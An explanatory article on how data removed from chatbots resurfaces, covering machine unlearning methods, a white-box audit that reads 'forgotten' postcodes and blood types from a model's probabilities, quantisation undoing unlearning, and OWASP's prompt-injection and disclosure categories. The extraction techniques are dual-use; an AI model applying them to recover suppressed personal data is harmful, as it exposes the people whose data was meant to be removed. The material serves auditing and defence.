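# How supposedly forgotten data resurfaces in chatbots through prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure

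## Where a chatbot's information comes from

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Developers sometimes try to remove information from a chatbot after training, for example because it is private or someone else owns it. Information resurfaces when it appears in a chatbot's output after the developer believed it was gone. Security engineers mostly encounter this under two entries in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks that a non-profit software-security foundation maintains. The entries are prompt injection, where input changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, and sensitive information disclosure, where an application exposes confidential data. How the information resurfaces depends on where it was, and a chatbot can draw on several places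 at once.

### The parts of a chatbot application

A chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law-journal article by a copyright scholar and a computer scientist, gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights store information about the training text, but not in the way a folder stores documents. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build a model typically cannot tell which information it has kept or where.

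ChatGPT is an application built around a model. Before every reply, the application assembles the text that the model will read, called the context window. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the window usually holds the developer's instructions (which users normally do not see), descriptions of tools, outside data and the conversation so far. Outside data often arrives by retrieval, in which the application searches a store of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the window. Many chatbots also keep saved memories, short notes about a user that the application can bring into later conversations. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region.

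When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the model itself ordinarily has not changed since the last visit. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) explains that a conversation does not update the model's weights; the application stores the messages separately and feeds them back as context. Current context windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, up to about a million. Months of conversation can exceed even that, so applications store the overflow elsewhere and retrieve parts of it when they seem relevant. Some applications also have the model summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary, a practice Anthropic calls compaction, so details can remain in the summary too.

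The application can also filter the model's output. As Lemley and Cooper point out, a product may never show users a passage that its model has memorised. A user who gets no answer therefore cannot tell whether the information is absent or blocked by another part of the system.

*Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), an expert report for a Council of Europe committee, treats the model and the system around it as separate sources of privacy risk. This distinction is also useful when removing data, since changing the model's weights does not affect a document index, and vice versa.

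### Memorisation

Much of what a model learns from its training text is general, such as grammar, common facts and how complaint letters are usually written. But some passages affect the model's weights so strongly that it can reproduce them word for word, which is called memorisation. At each step in a memorised passage, the original next token is far more likely than any alternative. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time.

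The main example is Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or between American and British spelling. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, but the same procedure, with prompts of various lengths, produced no near-verbatim text from it. It produced a plausible imitation that still named characters the prompt had not mentioned. So a model can fail to reproduce a book's text and still output facts about the book, whether it learned them from the book or from reviews. This matters to a person who wants an address removed, because a model could disclose the address without reproducing the text it came from.

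Repetition in the training data is the best-known reason why models memorize some text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplication, the size of the model and the length of training as the main causes. Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite a 2022 measurement by Kandpal and colleagues in which models generated sequences that occurred ten times in the training data, on average, about 1,000 times as often as sequences that occurred once.

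Models also memorise some rare text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. The study counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and a step on one text can partly undo what the model learned from another. This kept happening to passages that occurred more than five times in the data, but the repeats made up for the loss. Memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer were, on average, hardly affected by updates from other text, so they lasted without reinforcement. The team studied only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the training updates instead of replaying the original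 ones, so the mechanism remains open to doubt. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model won't memorise a detail just because it appeared on a single web page.

It is hard to say how much a model memorises overall. Lemley and Cooper mention estimates from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and warn that each depends on the model, the data and the testing method. If a model reproduces a text, that is evidence that the text is in its weights, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because another prompt might have succeeded.

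### In-context learning

A model can also use information that was not in its training data. If a user pastes in this week's delivery timetable and asks when the van comes on Thursday, the model will draw on the timetable to answer. If a prompt contains a few customer reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label, the model will usually supply the label. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its defining feature, according to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), is that the model adapts to what is in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

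The word "learning" is slightly misleading, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the next call needs a result from the previous one, the application has to put that result into the context window again, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dherin and colleagues at Google Research give a mathematical account of why the effect can look so much like training. For a simplified building block of a language model, they prove that reading some context has exactly the same effect on the output as leaving the context out and making a small, specific change to one layer of weights. The actual weights never change, so the effect disappears when the context is removed.

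Even if a developer removes a fact from the weights completely, the model will still state it if it appears in the context window. The window does not have to contain the full fact. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, in-context learning works when a model already knows enough to generalise from the few examples in front of it. Developers want to keep this general knowledge even when they remove specific facts.

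### Why developers remove information

The field of machine unlearning began with individuals' requests to delete their data. In 2014 a European court case about search engines established a "right to be forgotten", and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Soon after Italy had briefly banned ChatGPT over a suspected privacy breach, Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo (2023) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, pointed out that a language model has no page to delist, as a search engine does. Machine-learning researchers often assume that Article 17 applies to trained models, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the legal question is unsettled. They add that requiring a company to scrap a whole model over one person's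 request would probably be too broad a reading of the article, which is why researchers look for more selective methods.

Copyright is another motive. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most concern training, but two recent judgments dealt with the model itself. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, but an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in dispute. Under the Munich ruling, a developer who merely blocked the lyrics from appearing would still have the copy.

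Some data should never have been in the collection. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, warns that training data may accidentally include personal details and confidential documents. A password that a programmer left in public code is a typical case. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes as knowledge that makes malicious activities easier. The concern is what a user could do with the answer, even if nobody owns the information or has complained about it.

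Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. The developer has to choose the data to remove, called the forget set (*D*<sub>f</sub>). The rest of the training data *D* is the retain set, *D*<sub>r</sub> = *D* \ *D*<sub>f</sub>, on which the model should perform as well as before.

The division is harder than the notation suggests. People tend to ask for a person or a book to be removed, and Qiu and colleagues report that developers usually translate such a request into a collection of texts about that subject. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, caution that a convenient forget set can miss records that contributed to the same fact. They also caution that some of what a chatbot can draw on was never in *D*, because it entered the system after training.

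### One postcode in four places

Maren Holt, an invented person, runs a village choir and lives at the invented postcode QX4 7ZJ. A regional arts charity offers a chatbot that it built on a commercial language model. Holt's postcode appears in four parts of the system.

| Copy | How the postcode got there | How it can reach a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training document | The model's developer collected the choir's contact page from the web | Through the weights, if training encoded it |
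| Retrieval index | The charity indexed an old grant application | A search copies the passage into the context window |
| Saved memory | Holt mentioned it when she asked about a delivery of sheet music | The application adds the note to her later conversations |
| Log | The application recorded that conversation for debugging | Normally it cannot, unless a tool searches the logs or a later training run uses them |

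Holt moves house and asks for the old postcode to be deleted. If the developer deletes the contact page from its training collection, the model does not change, because training is over. Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unlearning Imperative* that fragments of personal information may remain recoverable from a model even after the original files have gone. Even if the developer also alters the weights and removes the postcode from the model completely, the grant application is still in the charity's index, and the next question about the choir may bring it up. The developer probably has no access to that index, and the charity has no access to the weights.

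Deleting the passage from the index leaves the saved memory and the log. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves any mention of the same fact in old chats. OpenAI advises users to delete both, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleted chats disappear from view at once, and according to *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI permanently deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and for data that no longer identifies the user. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, so a postcode from a conversation could enter the weights of a later model.

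*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports tests on LLM agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Deleting only the stored record made no difference, because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache (a temporary store that saves repeating work). *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, says that a request to forget has to reach every copy derived from the record. It also finds that research on removal has dealt almost entirely with the model's weights.

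Holt's postcode can resurface by three routes. In recovery, the model's weights still hold the postcode and a conversation draws it out. In reintroduction, the context window supplies the postcode, or enough pieces for the model to rebuild it. For instance, a neighbour might paste in an old choir newsletter and ask where to send a card. The third route is survival in another store, such as an index, a memory, a summary or a log, which has kept a copy that the deletion missed. As in reintroduction, a surviving copy generally reaches the reply through the context window. The remedy differs, however, because the charity can find and delete a forgotten grant application but can do little about the neighbour's newsletter.

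## What it means for information to be removed

Suppose the developer tells Maren Holt that its model no longer contains her old postcode. The developer may have trained a new model without the choir's contact page, which is the standard for exact unlearning. It may have adjusted the existing weights to try to get a similar result, which is approximate unlearning. Or it may only have stopped the model from stating the postcode, which is suppression. In all three cases, Holt might get no answer if she asks the chatbot for the postcode.

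### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance. A developer usually starts from random weights and shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A definition of exact unlearning therefore has to compare the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the condition in a form equivalent to this:

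ℒ(*U*(*M*, *D*<sub>f</sub>)) = ℒ(*M*<sub>r</sub>)

Here *M* is the model trained on all the data, *U* is the unlearning procedure, *M*<sub>r</sub> is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and ℒ is the probability distribution over possible models. If the condition holds, nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer unlearned the forget set or never used it.

Retraining from scratch meets the condition, but Qiu and colleagues call it generally infeasible for large language models. A developer who plans ahead can retrain less by splitting the data into subsets and saving copies of the model during training. When a removal request arrives, the developer restarts training from a copy that the forget set never influenced. This gives a verifiable guarantee, but it doesn't work for a model that was already trained in the ordinary way.

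Approximate unlearning allows a gap. In its formal version, the distance between the two distributions must stay below a chosen tolerance. One popular measure requires that, for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. The methods that developers actually use on language models rarely come with such a bound. According to Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, no theory currently guarantees that the most common family of methods removes the influence of any data. In practice, then, "approximate" describes what the developer is aiming for.

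Researchers can check whether information was removed when the experiment is small enough to retrain the model without it. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because no existing model had been trained on these profiles, the team could compare an unlearned model with one trained without the forget set, the profiles to be removed. None of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later studies for using the same profiles without the retrained model and counting a failure to give the right answer as success.

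Under the retraining standard, a model could unlearn the choir's page and still state Holt's postcode, if a parish newsletter in the training data also printed it. Yoon and colleagues accept this because they define unlearning as removing the influence of particular data, whatever the model can still answer. Conversely, suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. If it now declines to reproduce those solutions but keeps the extra skill, it has not unlearned them, because they still influence what it can do.

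*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines removal in terms of the fact rather than the documents. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the unlearned weights would have been predictably different had it been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected this, they still contain information about the date. Formally, the unlearned weights *U*(θ) and the answer *Y* must have zero mutual information, *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0. For Holt, this would mean that full access to the weights would not help anyone guess her postcode. The model would fail this test because of the newsletter, even if the developer had unlearned the choir's page exactly.

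### Input handling, model and decoding

Suppression leaves the information in place. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, divide a language-model system into three parts, *f* = (*h*, π, *g*). Input handling, *h*, prepares the text. The model, π, uses the text to assign a probability to each possible next token. Decoding, *g*, picks a token from those probabilities. Developers have tried to make systems forget by changing each of these parts.

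An application can alter the input by adding an instruction not to reveal certain details, or by garbling questions about them. It can also intervene during decoding by adjusting the model's scores before picking a token. In one design, a second model memorises the forget set, and the software subtracts a multiple of its scores from the main model's, which lowers the ranking of answers that both models favour.

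Neither change alters the model's weights. Anyone who can run the model without the altered input handling or decoding is running the original model, so Hu and colleagues conclude that such methods only mask the information. Some also require another copy of it. Ren and colleagues describe a design that keeps the forget data in a searchable store, so that the application can recognise a question about it and add a confidentiality instruction. With this design, the charity might have to store Holt's postcode again to keep it out of replies.

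Removing information from the weights requires changing π, but changing π can also just suppress the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts most methods that retrain the weights in its weakest category, behavioural suppression, where the model stops giving the information under ordinary prompting but may still contain it.

### The training objective

Most methods that change the weights use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if *p* is 0.01, it is about 4.6. Unlearning tries to raise the loss on the forget set without raising it elsewhere. Hu and colleagues write the general objective as a sum to maximise:

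average of *l*(*z*, π) over the forget set + λ × average of *R*(*z*, π) over a sample of the retain set

The first term is the loss on each forgotten text *z*. The second is larger when the model still performs well on retained text, and λ sets how much that matters. *R* commonly either continues ordinary training on the retained text or penalises any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's. Increasing one term tends to reduce the other, because the model uses the same weights for both sets of text.

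The objective rewards a higher loss on the forget set, even beyond the loss of a model retrained without that data, because it does not use such a model as a reference.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a sentence such as "Maren Holt's postcode is QX4 7ZJ", the software computes the probability that the model gives to each token and how a small change in each weight would affect those probabilities. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that makes the sentence more likely, while gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction. The software repeats this for every text in the forget set, usually several times.

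*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that gradient ascent made models forget chosen passages, with little or no loss of general ability in larger models. Later work found two serious weaknesses. The loss has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it after the model has stopped producing the answer. The procedure also penalises every token alike, including "postcode" and "is", which the model needs for other sentences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that after gradient ascent without a retain term, the model scored zero on questions about both the forget set and the retain set.

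Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the rejected half and fills it with the forget set. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to a forgotten answer, divided by the probability that it gave originally. Training minimises

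(2/β) · log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating this with respect to log *r* shows how hard each step pushes the probability down: 2*r*<sup>β</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>). At the start *r* is 1 and the push is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. If β is close to zero, the push hardly weakens and the method turns back into gradient ascent.

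NPO therefore does much less damage to the rest of the model. But it measures progress from the probability the original model gave the answer, so it too can leave the answer more or less likely than it would be in a model that never saw it.

### Representation misdirection and training to refuse

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to deal with hazardous knowledge. It acts on the model's intermediate results. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU chooses a layer, draws a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed. It then trains the model to minimise

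‖*h*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>original</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²,

averaged over both sets of text. In this formula *h* is the chosen layer's representation, rather than input handling. The first term moves the representation of forget-set text *x*<sub>f</sub> towards the meaningless point *cu*, where *c* sets how far out that point lies. The second holds the representation of retained text *x*<sub>r</sub> where it was in the original model. On forgotten subjects the later layers then have little to work with, and the replies become unreliable.

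Training a model to refuse is simpler. The developer takes questions about the forget set, replaces each answer with a reply such as "I don't know", and trains the model on the new pairs in the ordinary way. Questions about retained data keep their real answers. The postcode never appears in this training, so it doesn't directly change how the model ranks possible postcodes.

Ren and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both sort these methods by their aims, but they use different categories.

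| Method | What the training does | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Lowers the probability of forgotten text without limit | Intended to remove | Suppresses likelihood |
| NPO | Lowers it with a weakening push | Intended to remove | Suppresses likelihood |
| RMU | Scrambles representations of forgotten text | Intended to suppress | Obfuscates |
| Training to refuse | Rewards a refusal | Intended to suppress | Trains refusal behaviour |

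Ren and colleagues also doubt that the first two methods work as intended. They describe an experiment that compared a model's representations of forgotten, retained and never-seen examples from the same invented dataset. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen examples still lay close together, but the forgotten ones had moved far from both. If unlearning had really removed the information, the model should have treated forgotten examples like never-seen ones. Instead, it appeared to detect them and use them as a cue to answer badly.

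### An example with eight blood types

There are eight common blood types: A, B, AB and O, each positive or negative. Suppose researchers assign them at random to invented people, and the forget set includes the fact that one person is AB negative. A model that was never trained on this fact should give each type a probability of about 1/8, or 12.5%, for that person. The invented figures below illustrate how far from 12.5% a model's probabilities can be after unlearning.

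| Model | AB negative (true) | Each of the other seven | Loss on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Never saw the fact | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.01% | about 14.3% | 9.21 |

The last model almost never gives the right blood type, so it appears from its replies to have forgotten completely, but its weights still depend on the fact. It gives the right type a lower probability than the ignorant model does, and ranks it last. If the person had been O positive, O positive would be last instead. Someone who can see the probabilities and knows which way the training pushed can therefore read the answer from the bottom of the ranking.

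A general measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, could miss this. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. For the last model it would be 1.95, against a maximum of 2.08, so the model would appear to contain almost no information. With real people, the right comparison would be the frequency of each type in the population, because a model can learn those frequencies without containing any information about the individual.

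### Hu and colleagues' audit

Hu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They combined 20 first names with 20 surnames to make 400 invented people, and gave each one a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian-style postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each detail made 6,400 question-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-7B, the main subject of the study, learned to reproduce every answer word for word.

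Next they chose a detail to remove for a few people and tried five ways of removing it: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of the two retain terms, NPO, and training to refuse. They did not test RMU. They scored each model by its error on the forget set, from 0 for perfect recall to 1. For a postcode, the error was the share of its six characters that were wrong.

The auditor had white-box access, so it could see the model's weights and internal values as well as its replies. It also knew which unlearning method the developer had used and what form the missing detail took. The auditor looked for the possible values of that detail to which the model assigned the lowest probability if the method was gradient ascent, or the highest if it was refusal training.

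Gradient ascent plus the retain term that tracks the original model's predictions seemed to remove postcodes perfectly. The model answered with nonsense such as strings of repeated digits, and its error was 100%. Yet the auditor could still read up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes. This figure needs some care because it counts matching characters and the forget set covered only five people, with four questions each. The audit also greatly reduced the error in the tests on blood types and years of birth, which covered 20 people.

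The audit also recovered much of what refusal training had hidden. In DeepSeek-7B, it cut the error from 85% to 10% for blood types and from 82% to 3% for years of birth. It was least effective on insurance numbers, where the error fell from 53% to 33%. The simple audit was less effective against NPO, but NPO had also removed less, with an error of only 55% on years of birth before the audit. For postcodes and insurance numbers, a wider search through the NPO model's more likely answers still came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses.

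The best evidence that the audit found real traces comes from a comparison model that the team trained on everything except the forget set. The same audit did not change that model's error for postcodes or insurance numbers, and changed it only slightly for the other two details.

Hu and colleagues summarise such results with two numbers. An unlearned model is α-effective if its error on the forget set is at least α. It is β-robust if some white-box audit can bring the error down to β or lower. Despite the name, a low β means that the information is easy to recover. The difference α − β measures how much the audit recovered. In the postcode example, α is 1 and β is about 0.03, so the difference is about 0.97. A better audit could only lower β, so a high β shows that the audits tried so far have failed, but the information may still be in the model.

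As gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text continued, the model's replies got steadily worse and the audit became steadily more successful. Some higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, defeated the audit. But those models also lost much of their accuracy on the details they were supposed to keep, and in one case nearly all of it.

These models learned their facts through intensive fine-tuning on a small invented dataset, so the exact figures may not apply to a fact that appeared once in a large model's web training data. An ordinary chatbot user also can't access these probabilities and has to extract the information through conversation.

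### Compression can undo unlearning

Information can also come back without anyone looking for it. Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang and colleagues quantised models that had unlearned either news articles or the Harry Potter books. Before quantisation, the models whose unlearning method included a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, the average was 83%.

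In one Harry Potter test, the original model scored 99.8 out of 100 for reproducing the text. Gradient ascent with a retain term reduced this to 13.0, but 4-bit compression then raised it to 75.6. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 afterwards. Compression therefore exposed text that the unlearned model still held.

Rounding explains why 4-bit compression can undo unlearning. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit compression uses steps of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the steps are about 1.6, so 3 and 5 round to different values and the change survives. Accordingly, 8-bit compression had little effect in the experiments. The small training steps and retain terms that developers use to protect the rest of the model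 also keep the unlearned weights close to the originals.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, confined to the parts of the model most closely connected with the forget set. This largely prevented the return of the Harry Potter text, but in one version the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Hu and colleagues tested the compression result on private details, namely years of birth and insurance numbers, and found that it barely applies to them. After gradient ascent with the prediction-matching retain term, 4-bit compression left the error unchanged at 100% for insurance numbers and 85% for years of birth, but reading the probabilities lowered those errors to 11% and 7%. Hu and colleagues warn against assuming that findings about general knowledge apply to private information.

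The training settings may account for part of the difference. Hu and colleagues used learning rates of at least 0.0002, while the benchmark studies that Zhang and colleagues list used at most 0.00001. Higher learning rates tend to change the weights more, and larger changes are less likely to vanish in rounding. But the comparison is loose because Hu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked these models only by compressing them would have approved them even though they still held the private details.

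### Whether obfuscation counts as unlearning

Some methods obfuscate a fact by hiding it among false ones. For instance, a developer can train a model on invented biographies of Holt until it repeatedly gives wrong postcodes. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, presented at the EMNLP conference, that this adds knowledge without removing any. By their criterion, a model that has unlearned a fact should be as uncertain about the answer as if it had never seen the fact. Obfuscation moves probability from the true answer to a few false ones, so the model stays too confident, and the true answer can re-emerge when a question rules out the false ones.

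Researchers tested methods for removing information about ten real people with Wikipedia pages from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method obfuscated the information by training the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. The researchers' own method trained the model to give every option in multiple-choice questions about the target the same probability.

| Result on the forgotten people | Original model | Obfuscation | Equal probabilities |
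|---|---|---|---|
| Refused open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Right answers with five options | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The obfuscated model did clearly better, and for one pair of people it chose correctly 72% of the time, more often than the original model did. The paper's own method scored close to chance.

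The results on the yes-or-no questions were less clear. When forced to answer, the model trained towards equal probabilities said "yes" to true statements about 78% of the time and to false ones about 58% to 66%. The difference may be a trace of the facts, but 23 true statements are too few to settle it.

Sun and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between obfuscating information and removing it. A model obfuscated with unlimited false examples would spread its probability over every possible answer, which they would count as removal. But they object that nobody can supply enough examples for open-ended questions.

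Yoon and colleagues instead reserve "unlearning" for methods whose result matches a retrained model, and they also class training a model towards spread-out predictions as obfuscation. By that standard, the method Sun and colleagues distinguish from obfuscation would itself count as obfuscation. It teaches the model to be uncertain about particular people, and the study has no retrained model to show whether one that had never read about them would be uncertain in the same way. Such a model might not give all birthplaces equal probability, because a person's name alone can suggest a nationality.

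The stricter standard is the better guide to what a developer may claim. Near-chance answers are good evidence that a model will not reveal a fact in response to the questions tested, but Hu and colleagues' results show why they are weaker evidence that the fact has been removed from its weights.

### When suppression may be enough

Most users of commercial chatbots have only black-box access, meaning they can type questions and read replies but cannot inspect the weights or change the decoding. If no question brings out Holt's postcode, its place in a hidden ranking does her little harm. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, and that developers can even prefer it to removal where it meets the practical need. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping information out of replies is often enough when the goal is to control output, and object only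 to calling it unlearning.

Suppression can also do less harm to the model's general performance. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each removal request reduces that performance by 3%, 20 requests in a row could reduce it by about 45%. A filter outside the weights avoids this loss, and the developer can update it whenever a new request arrives. It can also block a fact that the model learned from several sources. Retraining without the choir's page would leave the postcode that the model learned from the parish newsletter, but a filter that recognises the postcode would still block it.

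The argument depends on access staying black-box and on the suppression surviving the questions that people actually ask. A developer that later publishes the weights gives everyone the access that Hu and colleagues' auditor had. Compressing the model may also bring back the suppressed information, even if the weights stay private. Where the law or a contract requires the data itself to be removed, preventing the model from outputting it may not be enough.

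## How OWASP defines the two risks and where resurfacing fits

If Holt's old postcode appears in a reply from the arts charity's chatbot, the charity's engineers have to record what went wrong and decide who should fix it. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has two obvious categories for this, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. But OWASP wrote both for security failures in general, and neither depends on whether anyone had tried to remove the information. Resurfaced information can fit one category, both or neither, and in a few cases the classification depends on a single word in the definitions.

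### Three editions of the list

The lists published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, have no legal force. But Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A risk that fits none of the entries may therefore never come up in an audit.

OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023. According to version 1.1, released that October, a team of nearly 500 experts, about 125 of them active contributors, made the list (OWASP, 2023). They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained. The ranking therefore reflected what specialists worried about most, and the project did not check it against a count of actual incidents until 2026.

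OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list. Sensitive information disclosure started sixth, rose to second in the 2025 edition (published in November 2024) and stayed there in the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, which OWASP (2026) released on August 3. The definitions changed more than the ranks did. The table paraphrases them from the 2023 list; OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* and *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*; and, for 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

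| Edition | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First: an attacker manipulates the model through crafted inputs | Sixth: an application reveals sensitive or confidential details through its output |
| 2025 | First: prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways | Second: an application risks exposing sensitive data, proprietary algorithms or confidential details through its output |
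| 2026 | First: input alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend | Second: a system exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel |

OWASP's 2023 definition of prompt injection required an attacker, but its 2025 definition includes injections that users cause by accident. Ordinary conversations can therefore meet the definition, which matters for removed information because many of the people who bring it back do so unintentionally.

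In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, project lead Steve Wilson explained why disclosure had moved up in 2025. He said developers often assume a language model will protect private data by itself, but repeated incidents had shown otherwise. Some of those incidents exposed data through model outputs and others through compromised systems.

The 2026 edition also covers more places where a disclosure can happen. Respan's summary of the entry lists retrieved passages, logs, embeddings (lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare texts by meaning), the model's written reasoning and the arguments it passes to its tools. So Holt's postcode could count as disclosed when it reaches a log that the wrong people can read, even if no chatbot user sees it.

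The same summary includes log-probabilities, the scores for possible next tokens. Hu and colleagues read "forgotten" postcodes from these scores in their audit. Under the 2026 entry, an application that passes these scores to its users would have to treat them as output, just like the reply.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It classified 6,639 of them, or 86%; the rest lacked enough detail. The community vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, calls this weighting deliberately conservative, because a single year of incident data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

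An entry with strong support in the vote can outrank one with a much higher incident score. If both measures ran from 0 to 1, an entry with a perfect vote score and no incidents would get 0.75, while an entry with a vote score of 0.6 and the highest possible incident score would get 0.70. Something similar happened with prompt injection, which came first even though it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

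Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates the risk because security teams are already spending money to prevent attacks. Invicti goes further and says that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

The count doesn't support that conclusion. Strong defences would produce few reports, but so would few serious attempts, or successful attacks that nobody noticed or published. Classification could also lower the count. When an injection leads to a leak, someone who assigns only one category to each incident might file it under disclosure and leave the injection uncounted.

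The disclosure data also fits poorly with OWASP's explanation that attention keeps injection out of the incident databases. Practitioners rank disclosure near the top too, so they presumably work to prevent it, yet it appears in the incident data about as often as their votes would suggest. One possible reason for the difference is that many disclosures are accidents, which defences against attackers do little to stop. To test OWASP's explanation properly, the project would need to know how many injections people attempt and how often those attempts succeed with and without particular defences.

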